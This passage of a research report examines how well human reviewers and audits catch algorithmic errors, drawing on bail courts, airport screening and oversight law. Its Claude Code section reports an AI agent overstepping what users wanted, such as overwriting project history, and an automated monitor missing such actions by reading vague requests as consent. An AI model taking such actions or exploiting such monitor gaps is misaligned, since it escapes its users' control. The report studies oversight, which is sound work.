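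Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested the effect of pay on another 100 participants. Some gained 20 pence for each correct prediction and lost 20 pence for each wrong one. They changed their answers after seeing the advice no more often than unpaid participants, and they were no more accurate (59.6%). Others lost 50 pence for one kind of mistake and 10 pence for the other. A heavier penalty for wrongly predicting a crime reduced predictions of a crime by 6.8 percentage points, and a heavier penalty for missing a crime raised them by 10.9 points. Neither penalty improved accuracy. People avoided the mistake that would cost them more and made more of the other kind, much as the effort model predicts for a judge who fears blame only for mistaken releases.

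Of the payments tested, only a reward for agreeing with the advice changed how people used it. Unpaid participants changed 7.6% of their answers after seeing the advice, while those rewarded for agreement changed about 14% to 16%. With the stronger reward, accuracy reached 64.5%, the highest in the experiment, because the program was more accurate than the participants. An agency that measured only accuracy might conclude that it should pay reviewers to agree. That would improve predictions on average but remove the human check on the program's mistakes.

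Paying participants for correct answers may have failed to improve their accuracy because they had already read the few lines available about each defendant. In the effort model, higher stakes help by making a longer check worthwhile, but here a longer check would only have meant rereading three sentences. The result is fair evidence that pay does not make people better at guessing, but much weaker evidence about whether accountability would lead a judge to open a file.

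### What a short case can hide

A surrogate check is hard to detect when the whole case is a short paragraph. In Green and Chen's experiments, participants could read the whole profile quickly, and the tool had used almost every fact in it. No profile contained anything like Hall's letter, a fact that the tool lacked, that took effort to find, and that would change the answer.

Even good scores in these experiments do not show that people examined the cases. In the second 2019 experiment, 32.3% of the defendants missed court or were rearrested. Someone who answered "30%" for every defendant, without reading a single profile, could expect a score of

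0.323 × 0.51 + 0.677 × 0.91 = 0.781.

The best group of participants, who made their own estimate before seeing the tool's, scored 0.782. For loans, the same lazy answer would have scored 0.806, better than the 0.802 scored by people who saw the tool's estimate with the case. The participants read the profiles, and their estimates varied from person to person. But reading the profiles barely improved their scores, so this measure can't separate careful reviewers from those who have stopped looking at the profiles.

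Agudo and colleagues avoided this problem by building cases with a clear right answer. Their design has the opposite weakness, because the AI's error is too easy to find. All seven witness statements in a case pointed the same way, and five did so clearly. A participant who read only one statement, chosen at random, would have had at least a 71% chance of seeing plainly that the AI was wrong. In a real file, six documents might support the recommendation and one might overturn it, so reading one at random would reveal the mistake only 14% of the time.

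In both Buçinca's meal experiments and the experiments with images of cells, the picture contains the answer, so anyone who looks at it properly is making a full check. These experiments are good tests of whether people defer to a recommendation without looking at the case at all. They can't show what happens when a reviewer looks at the wrong part of the case, because these cases have almost no wrong part to look at.

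Experiments would benefit from longer files in which most of the documents support the AI's answer and one page contradicts it. Researchers could leave that page out of some people's files and compare their decisions with those of people who received it.

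## Tests with planted errors

An auditor can plant errors among a reviewer's real cases and record which errors the reviewer stops. Unlike a laboratory study, this tests reviewers doing their real jobs, and the auditor knows which recommendations were wrong, which court records rarely show.

Tests with planted errors are now most common in airport security, but the idea is older. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for people who monitored radar screens or inspected factory goods.

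### Threats projected into luggage

Many airports use a system called threat image projection (TIP), which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Airports do this to between 1% and 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system tells her at once whether it was planted. If it was, she checks the bag again without the added image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose catch rate is too low, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results.

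Buser and colleagues tested whether screeners' TIP results predict how well they find real threats. They compared 474 screeners' results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the projected threats were also more likely to catch the real ones. An earlier study found a modest correlation (0.31) in one dataset and none in another, so the evidence that performance on planted threats predicts performance on real ones is good but not uniform.

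### Why people miss rare errors

Airports also plant threats because real ones are so rare that screeners may stop expecting them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. (A later account, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives the lower share as 2%.)

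Experts make the same mistake in their own field. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so only about 1% of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of these six readers, and seven were found by all six.

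The six readers knew the later session was a study, which may have made them look harder. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should be more motivated when they think a real patient's health is at stake. Both could be true, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

Rarity seems mainly to affect how much evidence people demand before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. As targets became rarer, people grew much readier to answer "nothing there", but they did not become reliably worse at telling targets from other objects. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average probably overstates the effect. Some misses also come from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people often knew they had just missed a target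 and corrected themselves when given the chance. Letting people correct their answers helps much less when the search is difficult.

A reviewer of a mostly correct system is in a similar position. If 98 of every 100 recommendations are right, "approve" is nearly always the right answer, and the reviewer will want a strong reason before giving any other. This adds to the effort model's prediction that she will check less when errors are rare. The comparison is only an analogy, because finding a gun in a picture is a different task from noticing that a hospital letter explains a missed hearing.

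Each kind of error is even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A judge might therefore notice wrong criminal records, which she sees every month, but miss a hospital stay, which she sees once a year.

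A test can also mislead when errors are more common in it than in ordinary work. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and its reviewers miss errors at the same rates as Wolfe's volunteers. An auditor who tests them on a batch in which half the cases are wrong will measure a miss rate of 7% and expect them to miss 7 of the 100 errors, but they will miss 30 because errors are rarer in their ordinary work.

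### One dangerous command

The largest published test of this kind on people reviewing an AI system comes from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, uses an AI model to write software and run commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer to approve commands before running them. In "auto mode", a second AI model checks the commands instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the developer's own systems.

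Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

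Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
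| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check after auto mode. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. People may stop reading after approving dozens of harmless commands, or those who approve everything at a glance may get through more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and the article does not state whether the timing of the command was random.

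The experiment recorded testers' decisions but not what they looked at, so it can't show whether they deferred to the AI or checked an easy substitute, such as the command's first word. A few testers may have read the whole line without understanding it.

### Commands and plans

In ordinary use, developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The same people seem to review commands passively despite being demanding about plans.

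A developer reviewing a plan can compare it with what she asked for, and rejecting it gets her a better one. A permission request, by contrast, interrupts her work, often concerns a single line of code, and may be one of hundreds that day. To judge it, she may need to know which files the command will affect, and refusing it delays a job she wants finished.

Developers might also reject more plans simply because more of them are bad. The 39% figure partly addresses this, because it is an average of the rates at which developers reject bad plans and good plans, weighted by how many plans are of each kind. At least one of those rates must be 39% or higher. So unless developers reject good plans more often than bad ones, they reject at least 39% of the bad ones, nearly three times the testers' catch rate for dangerous commands.

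Developers must also see many bad plans. If they never rejected a good plan, at least 39% of plans must be bad, and dangerous commands are surely much rarer than that. Both explanations are therefore probably right, and the research on rare targets suggests that people may review plans better partly because they so often find something wrong.

A "bad" plan here is one the developer does not want, and she is well placed to recognise it. Nobody has reported planting a dangerous step in an otherwise attractive plan. Developers might catch such a step no more often than the testers caught the dangerous command.

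### What the experiment leaves open

The testers had nothing to lose if a command wiped out the project, so the effort model predicts that they would check less carefully than developers working on their own code. The catch rate among developers could therefore be well above 13.6%. However, many developers with something to lose have turned off some or all of the requests. Anthropic reports that about half of the active users of its command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

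Some evidence comes from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Developers chose which mode to use, though, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic published the results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in a large gap between people and its automated check. It also decided which commands counted as "clearly dangerous", and such commands suit an automated check. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The article called auto mode "arguably" a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action by hand.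 The later experiment doesn't contradict this, because most of its testers were evidently not reviewing carefully.

Most of those misses looked like surrogate checks by the machine. The automated check usually recognised that the action was dangerous, but then accepted something that resembled permission. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to the code), the automated check treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history, without checking whether the user had approved that particular action.

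A catch rate is also incomplete without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every error. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions in the earlier tests. The announcement includes no false-alarm rate for the 1,053 testers.

None of these objections comes close to explaining the main result, because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match auto mode. But the objections do make 13.6% a poor estimate for other reviewers, such as a judge with a five-minute hearing or a developer who has just lost a database.

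### How precise a catch rate is

A catch rate is a percentage from a sample, so it has a margin of error. For *n* planted cases and a catch rate of *p*, the usual 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| | Caught | Catch rate | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% | ±2 |
| Radiologists in the clinic | 35 of 50 | 70% | ±13 |
| An invented office | 40 of 50 | 80% | ±11 |
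| A smaller invented office | 9 of 20 | 45% | ±22 |

The office that caught 40 of 50 planted errors could have a true catch rate from 69% to 91%. Halving that margin of error takes four times as many plants. Even 50 can take a long time to review, because plants have to remain rare. If a reviewer handles 20 cases a day and 2% of them are plants, she will need 125 working days to see 50.

The margin for Anthropic's testers applies to the whole group. Because each tester had only one command, the experiment can't show whether every tester would catch about one command in seven or whether a seventh of the testers would catch nearly all the commands and the rest none. An employer would change the task in the first case and retrain or replace people in the second.

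Scoring individuals takes many more plants. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. After about 100 plants per screener, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and 30% was noise. If a test is *k* times as long, its reliability *r* becomes

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

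With 200 plants, reliability would be 0.82, and reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person being scored. The airport they studied could meet this standard because it showed each screener an average of more than 1,600 plants, but few courts or welfare offices could plant enough errors to do the same.

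The margin of error also covers only chance. A thousand badly chosen plants will give a very precise answer to the wrong question.

### How planting fails

Reviewers may learn to tell planted errors from real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 projected threats. The screeners considered 34% of them unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle, and others were where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener can score well by looking for floating objects, which replaces one surrogate check with another.

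Obvious plants also inflate the catch rate. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projected threats. If they caught every unrealistic one, which would be 34 of every 100 plants, they caught only 54 of the 66 realistic ones, or 82%. Realism depended greatly on where the system put the threat. Screeners found fault with 65% of the images that showed it among loose items in a tray, but with only 8% of those that showed it inside a bag.

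In a bail court, an obvious planted error might be a file that gives the defendant's age as 131. Judges would soon learn to catch such errors by glancing at the age. A better planted error would resemble Hall's case, with a correct form, plausible scores and a hospital letter whose dates match the missed hearing.

Even realistic planted errors may teach reviewers to find only the errors the auditor thought of. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students search for two rare targets, a T and an O, among similar letters. When every planted target was the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter in the other trials but no better at finding the one never planted. In a related experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target that was planted more often. An office that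 plants only wrong criminal records could therefore see its catch rate rise every year while its judges kept missing hospital letters.

Planting errors frequently can make reviewers more suspicious without making them better at recognizing errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested a system in which one person read each simulated scan and extra plants raised the share of scans with a target from 4% to 44%. Compared with having two people read each scan, this system produced more correct detections but also more false alarms, and readers were not clearly better at telling scans with targets from those without. Becker and colleagues found more detections with no increase in false alarms, but the letters in their study were much easier to tell apart. In a court, the extra false alarms would be sound recommendations that judges changed without good reason.

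An auditor needs many planted errors to measure the catch rate precisely, but if she plants too many, she will measure how people review when they expect errors.

Feedback can help or hurt depending on which cases it covers. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more willing to answer "nothing there" when they learned the result of every case, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the planted cases, and the students who received it found more targets overall.

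An auditor can hold back some planted errors to check whether reviewers have learned to catch more than the ones they have already seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this when it tested auto mode with invented attacks. It gave Anthropic one set to use in improving the automated check, then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks in the second set that the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

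## Designing and auditing a review

An office can plant errors to find out how many its reviewers stop, but few rules on human review require this. Most require only that a person take part in the decision, and some add that the person must have training or the power to disagree.

### What the rules require

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and tool manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion. Seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Together, those seven suggested that a reviewer should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh all relevant information.

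Green argues that none of this protects people reliably. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person sign them. Discretion to override an algorithm helps only if people use it well, and most of the studies he cites found that they use it in harmful ways. He adds that judging whether an algorithm's prediction is good can be harder than making one's own prediction.

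One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a tool has no purpose if it may never change a decision.

Green also thinks that oversight rules shift blame onto the people with the least power. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors, who chose to use the system, more responsible than the detectives.

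Green therefore wants agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. An agency would test the proposed review in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. It would publish the evidence, and the public or an elected body would approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the council's approval.

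The evidence supports this burden of proof better than it supports Green's pessimism about reviewers. Allegheny County's screeners followed faulty scores less often than correct ones, and Dane County's tool was not clearly better than its judges, however their mistakes were weighted. People can sometimes oversee an algorithm, but an agency shouldn't assume that its own staff are doing so.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". A separate directive applies similar limits to the police. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which a lender had refused a woman a loan after the German company SCHUFA gave her a poor credit score. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The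 German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender would be unable to explain it.

The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". That refusal rate indicates how much the score influences the lender, but not whether the decisions are right. Like any agreement rate, it can also overstate the influence, because the lender might have refused many of the same people without the score.

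The EU's AI Act comes closer to testing results. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

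These duties have not started. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Law enforcement is among the uses with the earlier date, which was originally 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that suppliers may treat a printed notice as enough to meet their duty on automation bias. They argue that the word "effectively" in the Act should require suppliers to reduce the bias. But they expect enforcement to be hard, because a single decision rarely proves bias and there is no outside standard for judging whether a court's decision is correct.

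In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". This rule replaced the UK's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. Anyone applying the new rule must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. The SCHUFA ruling also concerns how much an automated evaluation influences a decision.

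Regulators' guidance is more specific. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), lists useful questions, such as whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and whether they can correct its data, though it is not intended as a checklist. In one of its examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment, which is the same kind of fact as Hall's hospital stay.

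The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) sets the clearest test of outcomes. It defines effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. It advises organisations to presume that the system is deciding when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations, but states that it does not offer a legal interpretation.

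| Rule or guidance | Main requirement | Test of outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision not solely automated | No, but influence matters after SCHUFA |
| EU AI Act | Effective oversight by competent, trained people with authority | Implied by "effectively", with no measure |
| UK 2025 Act | Meaningful human involvement | No, but influence matters |
| Dutch draft | Room to consider all relevant facts, with attention to workload, authority and testing | No pass mark |
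| EDPS | Involvement that improves decisions | Yes, but not binding |

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) found the same gap in 37 UK and EU documents current in October 2026. Under these documents, organisations were generally expected to test AI and have people review it, but could choose most of the measures and pass marks themselves. One UK framework suggests, as an illustration, that reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable, but a system would score 100% if its reviewers approved everything.

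### Three reviewers

An organisation that has to choose its own measure will probably start with what its computers already record, such as the override rate. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 500 are wrong, and three reviewers each review all of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 50 | 300 | 20 |
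| Right recommendations spoiled | 50 | 100 | 380 |
| Errors left | 500 | 300 | 860 |

The number of errors left is

500 − errors corrected + errors introduced.

Reviewer A introduces as many errors as she corrects. Reviewers B and C both have an override rate of 4%, but B removes 200 errors, while C, who picks cases at random, adds 360.

Under some of the guidance in Green's survey, decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. By that standard, Reviewer C does as well as Reviewer B and better than Reviewer A, although she does far more damage than either. If a manager responds by telling A to override more often, A might become like B or like C, and the override rate won't show which.

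Review time can prove that a check was too short, but not that it was good. If reading the file takes at least four minutes and 30% of logged approvals took less, at least 30% of the approved cases did not get a proper check. The other 70% may have, or the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Average times are even less informative, because a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of 90 cases and 25.5 minutes on each of 10 has the same average as one who spends three minutes on every case.

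Written reasons are also easy to misread. Reviewer C could write "serious charge" on most of her 400 overrides, and many would look sensible. To test the reasons, an auditor could take ten, remove the names, and ask a colleague to match them to the ten files. Guessing would produce one correct match on average. If the colleague does no better, the reasons contain nothing specific to the cases. If the colleague matches all ten, the reviewer has at least used details from each file, though they may be the wrong details. This test is only a suggestion, and it would work best if it covered approvals as well as overrides.

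### Measuring the effect of a review

Two papers from 2026 propose measures that would distinguish between these reviewers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this: people can take over when a system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either one alone.

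Reviewer B detects errors well, but whether she meets the most demanding standard depends on how many mistakes she would make without the system. If she would make 400, she meets it, because the 300 that remain after her review are fewer than either she or the system would make alone. If she would make only 200, the office would do better to switch the system off. An override log can't show which is true, because it includes only decisions she made with a recommendation.

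Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a measure for software security that could also apply here. It compares how often a checker misses two kinds of error:

ratio = miss rate on the system's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently planted errors.

A ratio of 1 means the checker's failures are independent of the system's. A higher ratio means the checker and the system tend to fail on the same cases. In this invented example, half the cases are simple and half are complicated.

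| | System is wrong | Reviewer misses the error | Cases with an error that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Complicated cases | 9% | 80% | 7.2% |
| All cases | 5% | 50% | 3.7% |

If an auditor spreads planted errors evenly over both halves, the reviewer will miss 50% of them. The auditor might then expect errors to get through in 2.5% of cases (5% × 50%). The real figure is 3.7%, because most of the system's errors are in the cases that the reviewer also finds hard. She misses 74% of the system's errors (3.7/5), which is about 1.5 times the rate for planted errors (74/50).

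A catch rate from planted errors can therefore overstate how well reviewers catch the system's own errors, even if every planted error is realistic. Ghanem also points out that a reviewer who reads the system's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. In a court, finding enough of the tool's own errors to calculate the ratio is difficult and requires someone to re-examine cases that the first reviewer approved.

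### A procedure for the bail court

The court that decides Hall's case could combine these ideas in seven steps. The first four are meant to improve the review, and the last three to measure it. The evidence is about individual steps, not the whole procedure.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| List the ways a recommendation can be wrong | Reasoning |
| Check that the file contains evidence of each | Reasoning, with some support from Allegheny County |
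| Record a judgment before the recommendation appears | Laboratory experiments, with small gains |
| Require equal effort to accept and to reject | Reasoning |
| Plant errors of each type | Airport data and laboratory experiments |
| Withhold some recommendations at random | A randomised trial in a court |
| Re-review a sample of agreements | Reasoning and sampling theory |

The court would start by listing the mistakes that matter, because a reviewer told only to "exercise judgment" has no particular reason to look for a hospital letter. For the recommendation in Hall's case, the list and the file check might look like this.

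| How level 2 could be wrong | Evidence that would reveal it | In the judge's file? |
|---|---|---|
| One of the convictions belongs to another man | Fingerprint record | No |
| Hall had a good excuse for the missed hearing | Hospital letter and court calendar | Only if his lawyer brings them |
| The officer added up the points wrongly | Completed form and scoring rules | Yes |
| The grid ignores a threat to a witness | Witness statement | Sometimes |

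The answers in the last column are invented, but a real court could fill it in by pulling 50 old files. Each "no" is a type of error that even the most diligent judge would miss. Gaube and colleagues' first condition for monitoring is that the information is available, followed by the reviewer's ability to notice and interpret it. This court should therefore get fingerprint records and ask the defence about missed hearings before it spends money on training. Allegheny County's screeners could resist faulty scores partly because they had other information about the family.

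Next, the judge would read the facts and record a release level before seeing the scores or the recommendation. In laboratory studies, judging first improved accuracy slightly, though one small study suggested that people who expect help may rush their first answer. The form could also ask which fact would most change her mind. If she writes "whether he really was in hospital", she has identified what she needs to check, but if she writes "the charge" in every case, she is making a surrogate check.

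If a judge had to give reasons for every decision, she would do the same amount of work whether she accepted the recommendation or rejected it. Many agencies require reasons only for overrides, which makes agreeing easier. But long explanations for every case would take a lot of time. In an office with 10,000 cases and a 4% override rate, three-minute explanations would take 20 hours a year for overrides alone and 500 hours for all cases. A 30-second form for every case would take 83 hours. The judge could use it to record which mistakes from a list she looked for and which document she used.

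Some Kentucky judges may have deferred to recommendations partly because overriding them took more effort. A trial could test this by having some reviewers fill out the same short form whether they accept or override a recommendation, and others fill out a form only when they override.

When the auditor plants errors, she should report the catch rate separately for each type. Suppose she plants 40 wrong convictions and 10 valid hospital letters, and the reviewers catch 38 of the convictions and one of the letters. The overall catch rate is 78%, but the rate for letters, the cases like Hall's, is 10%.

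The auditor should also plant some correct recommendations that look suspicious, so that she can count false alarms. Four versions of Hall's file would be enough for a simple test. Two would have only the theft charge and two would add the assault. In each pair, the dates on the hospital letter would match the missed hearing in one file and not in the other. A judge may reasonably be stricter when there is an assault. But if the judge's answer never depends on whether the dates match, under either charge, she isn't using the letter. The auditor would need to spread the four versions over several months, change the incidental details and repeat the test, since one set of answers could easily be due to chance.

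For a random share of real cases, the court would withhold the scores and the recommendation but still give the judge the criminal record and other facts. Comparing these cases with the rest would show how much the recommendation changes her decisions. With outcome data, the court could also estimate the change in mistakes, as the researchers did in Dane County. The court would need many cases. If judges agree with the tool about 73% of the time, 100 cases in each group give a margin of error of 12 percentage points on the difference in agreement between the groups, and 1,000 in each give about 4. A small court would have to pool several years of cases or combine its cases with those of neighbouring courts.

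Finally, a second reviewer would examine a sample of the cases in which the judge agreed with the tool. Audits that look only at overrides miss most of the problem. Of the 300 errors that Reviewer B leaves, 200 are among her 9,600 agreements, where nobody has flagged anything. An auditor could estimate her catch rate on real errors like this:

1. Re-review 480 agreements (5%) and find 10 errors. Multiplying by 20 gives about 200 missed errors.
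2. Re-review 100 overrides (25%) and find that 75 were right. Multiplying by 4 gives about 300 corrected errors.
3. Divide the corrected errors by all the errors: 300/(300 + 200) = 60%.

Chance variation in the 10 errors alone means the true catch rate could be from about 45% to 76%. The estimate also assumes that the second reviewer is always right. If she found only half the errors in the agreements, the auditor would estimate 100 missed errors and a catch rate of 75%, so a careless audit makes the first review look better. The auditor can guard against this by hiding the first decision from the second reviewer and giving her some planted errors too.

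She should also keep the cases on which reviewers disagree, because dropping them can raise measured accuracy without improving any answer. Yorke had eight versions of a system built on the language model GPT-4o sort 1,199 parliamentary questions by topic. Keeping only the questions on which all eight agreed raised the main version's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same answer, which differed from the human one. Reviewers can also agree because they share a shortcut, as two judges would if both looked only at the charge.

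Planting and re-review are limited in what they can measure, as Laux and Ruschemeier's point about courts shows. Two careful judges may disagree about whether Hall needs supervision, and no outside authority can settle which of them is right. But there is a right answer about whether a conviction is his and whether the dates on a letter match. The audit should concentrate on mistakes about facts like these and treat other disagreements as reasons for discussion rather than errors.

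### Cost

The procedure would take a court about 833 hours a year, assuming 10,000 hearings at five minutes each. Both assumptions are invented.

| Extra work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| First judgment, one minute per case | 167 |
| Short form, 30 seconds per case | 83 |
| 200 planted cases at five minutes each | 17 |
| 580 re-reviews at ten minutes each | 97 |
| Total | 364 |

That is 44% more time, not counting writing realistic plants. If the procedure made every Reviewer A in a court work like Reviewer B, it would prevent 200 wrong decisions at less than two hours each, which is short compared with a night in jail. If it prevented only 20, each would take about 18 hours. A court can't know in advance which estimate is closer, so it would make sense to try the procedure in one courtroom first.

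An office could save time by reviewing only the cases in which the system is unsure. Yorke tested a rule that flagged an answer for human review if the model's score for it was below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the version of the system. In the version where it flagged 0.9%, the remaining answers were hardly more accurate than the full set (68.7% against 68.5%). The scores in that version may not have measured the model's confidence in its final answer, and an office could make the same mistake. Before relying on such a rule, the office should check a sample of the cases it lets through.

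### Gaming

Any measure that affects someone's career gives them a reason to improve the number instead of the work. A reviewer judged only by her catch rate might reject everything, unless the auditor also counts false alarms. She might type "level 2" as her first judgment in every case, but the auditor can detect this by checking whether her first judgments vary with the facts. Reviewers may also warn each other about planted cases.

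Managers have even more opportunity to skew the results, because they can plant obvious errors, choose lenient second reviewers, or drop the types of error that produce embarrassing results. Someone outside the office should therefore choose the planted errors and keep some types secret. The office should publish the number of planted errors and the results for each type. It would also help to use the results at first to fix the files and forms rather than to punish individuals, since few offices can plant enough errors to score one person reliably.

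### The ethics of testing on real cases

A missed plant must never harm anyone. Airports meet this condition because the planted gun exists only in the image, and Anthropic met it because the dangerous command could not run. The condition is harder to meet in a bail hearing, because the judge's order takes effect at once. Giving a judge a false recommendation about a real person and hoping she notices would be indefensible.

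The court could plant errors earlier, in the files that pretrial officers check before a hearing, and have a supervisor remove them before the files reach the judge. It could test the judges separately with invented files. The judges would know it was an exercise and would probably try harder, so their results would be closer to their best performance than to their usual one. Reviewers should know that there are planted errors, but not which files contain them. Telling them makes the test a little less natural but avoids a secret that would damage trust when it came out.

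Withholding a recommendation raises a different problem, because some defendants lose useful help by chance if the tool helps judges. If it misleads judges, the defendants who get the recommendation are worse off. When nobody knows which is true, choosing at random who gets the recommendation is fair and is the best way to find out. Dane County's court did this with no clear effect on mistakes.

Once a court has good evidence that its tool helps, withholding the recommendation in some cases becomes harder to justify. The court could instead show it in every case, but only after the judge has recorded her first view, though this gives a less accurate baseline.

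Re-review creates a duty to correct the errors it finds. If the second reviewer finds that Hall should have been on level 1, the court has to correct the order, and it can do so only if the reviewer looks at the case within days. A re-review after the case has closed might improve the statistics, but it would not help the person whose case was reviewed.

### Not using the tool

Green would first ask whether the court should have the tool at all. He sorts decisions by how much individual discretion they need and by how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the decision can be left mostly to the algorithm. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the two mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm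 helps them.

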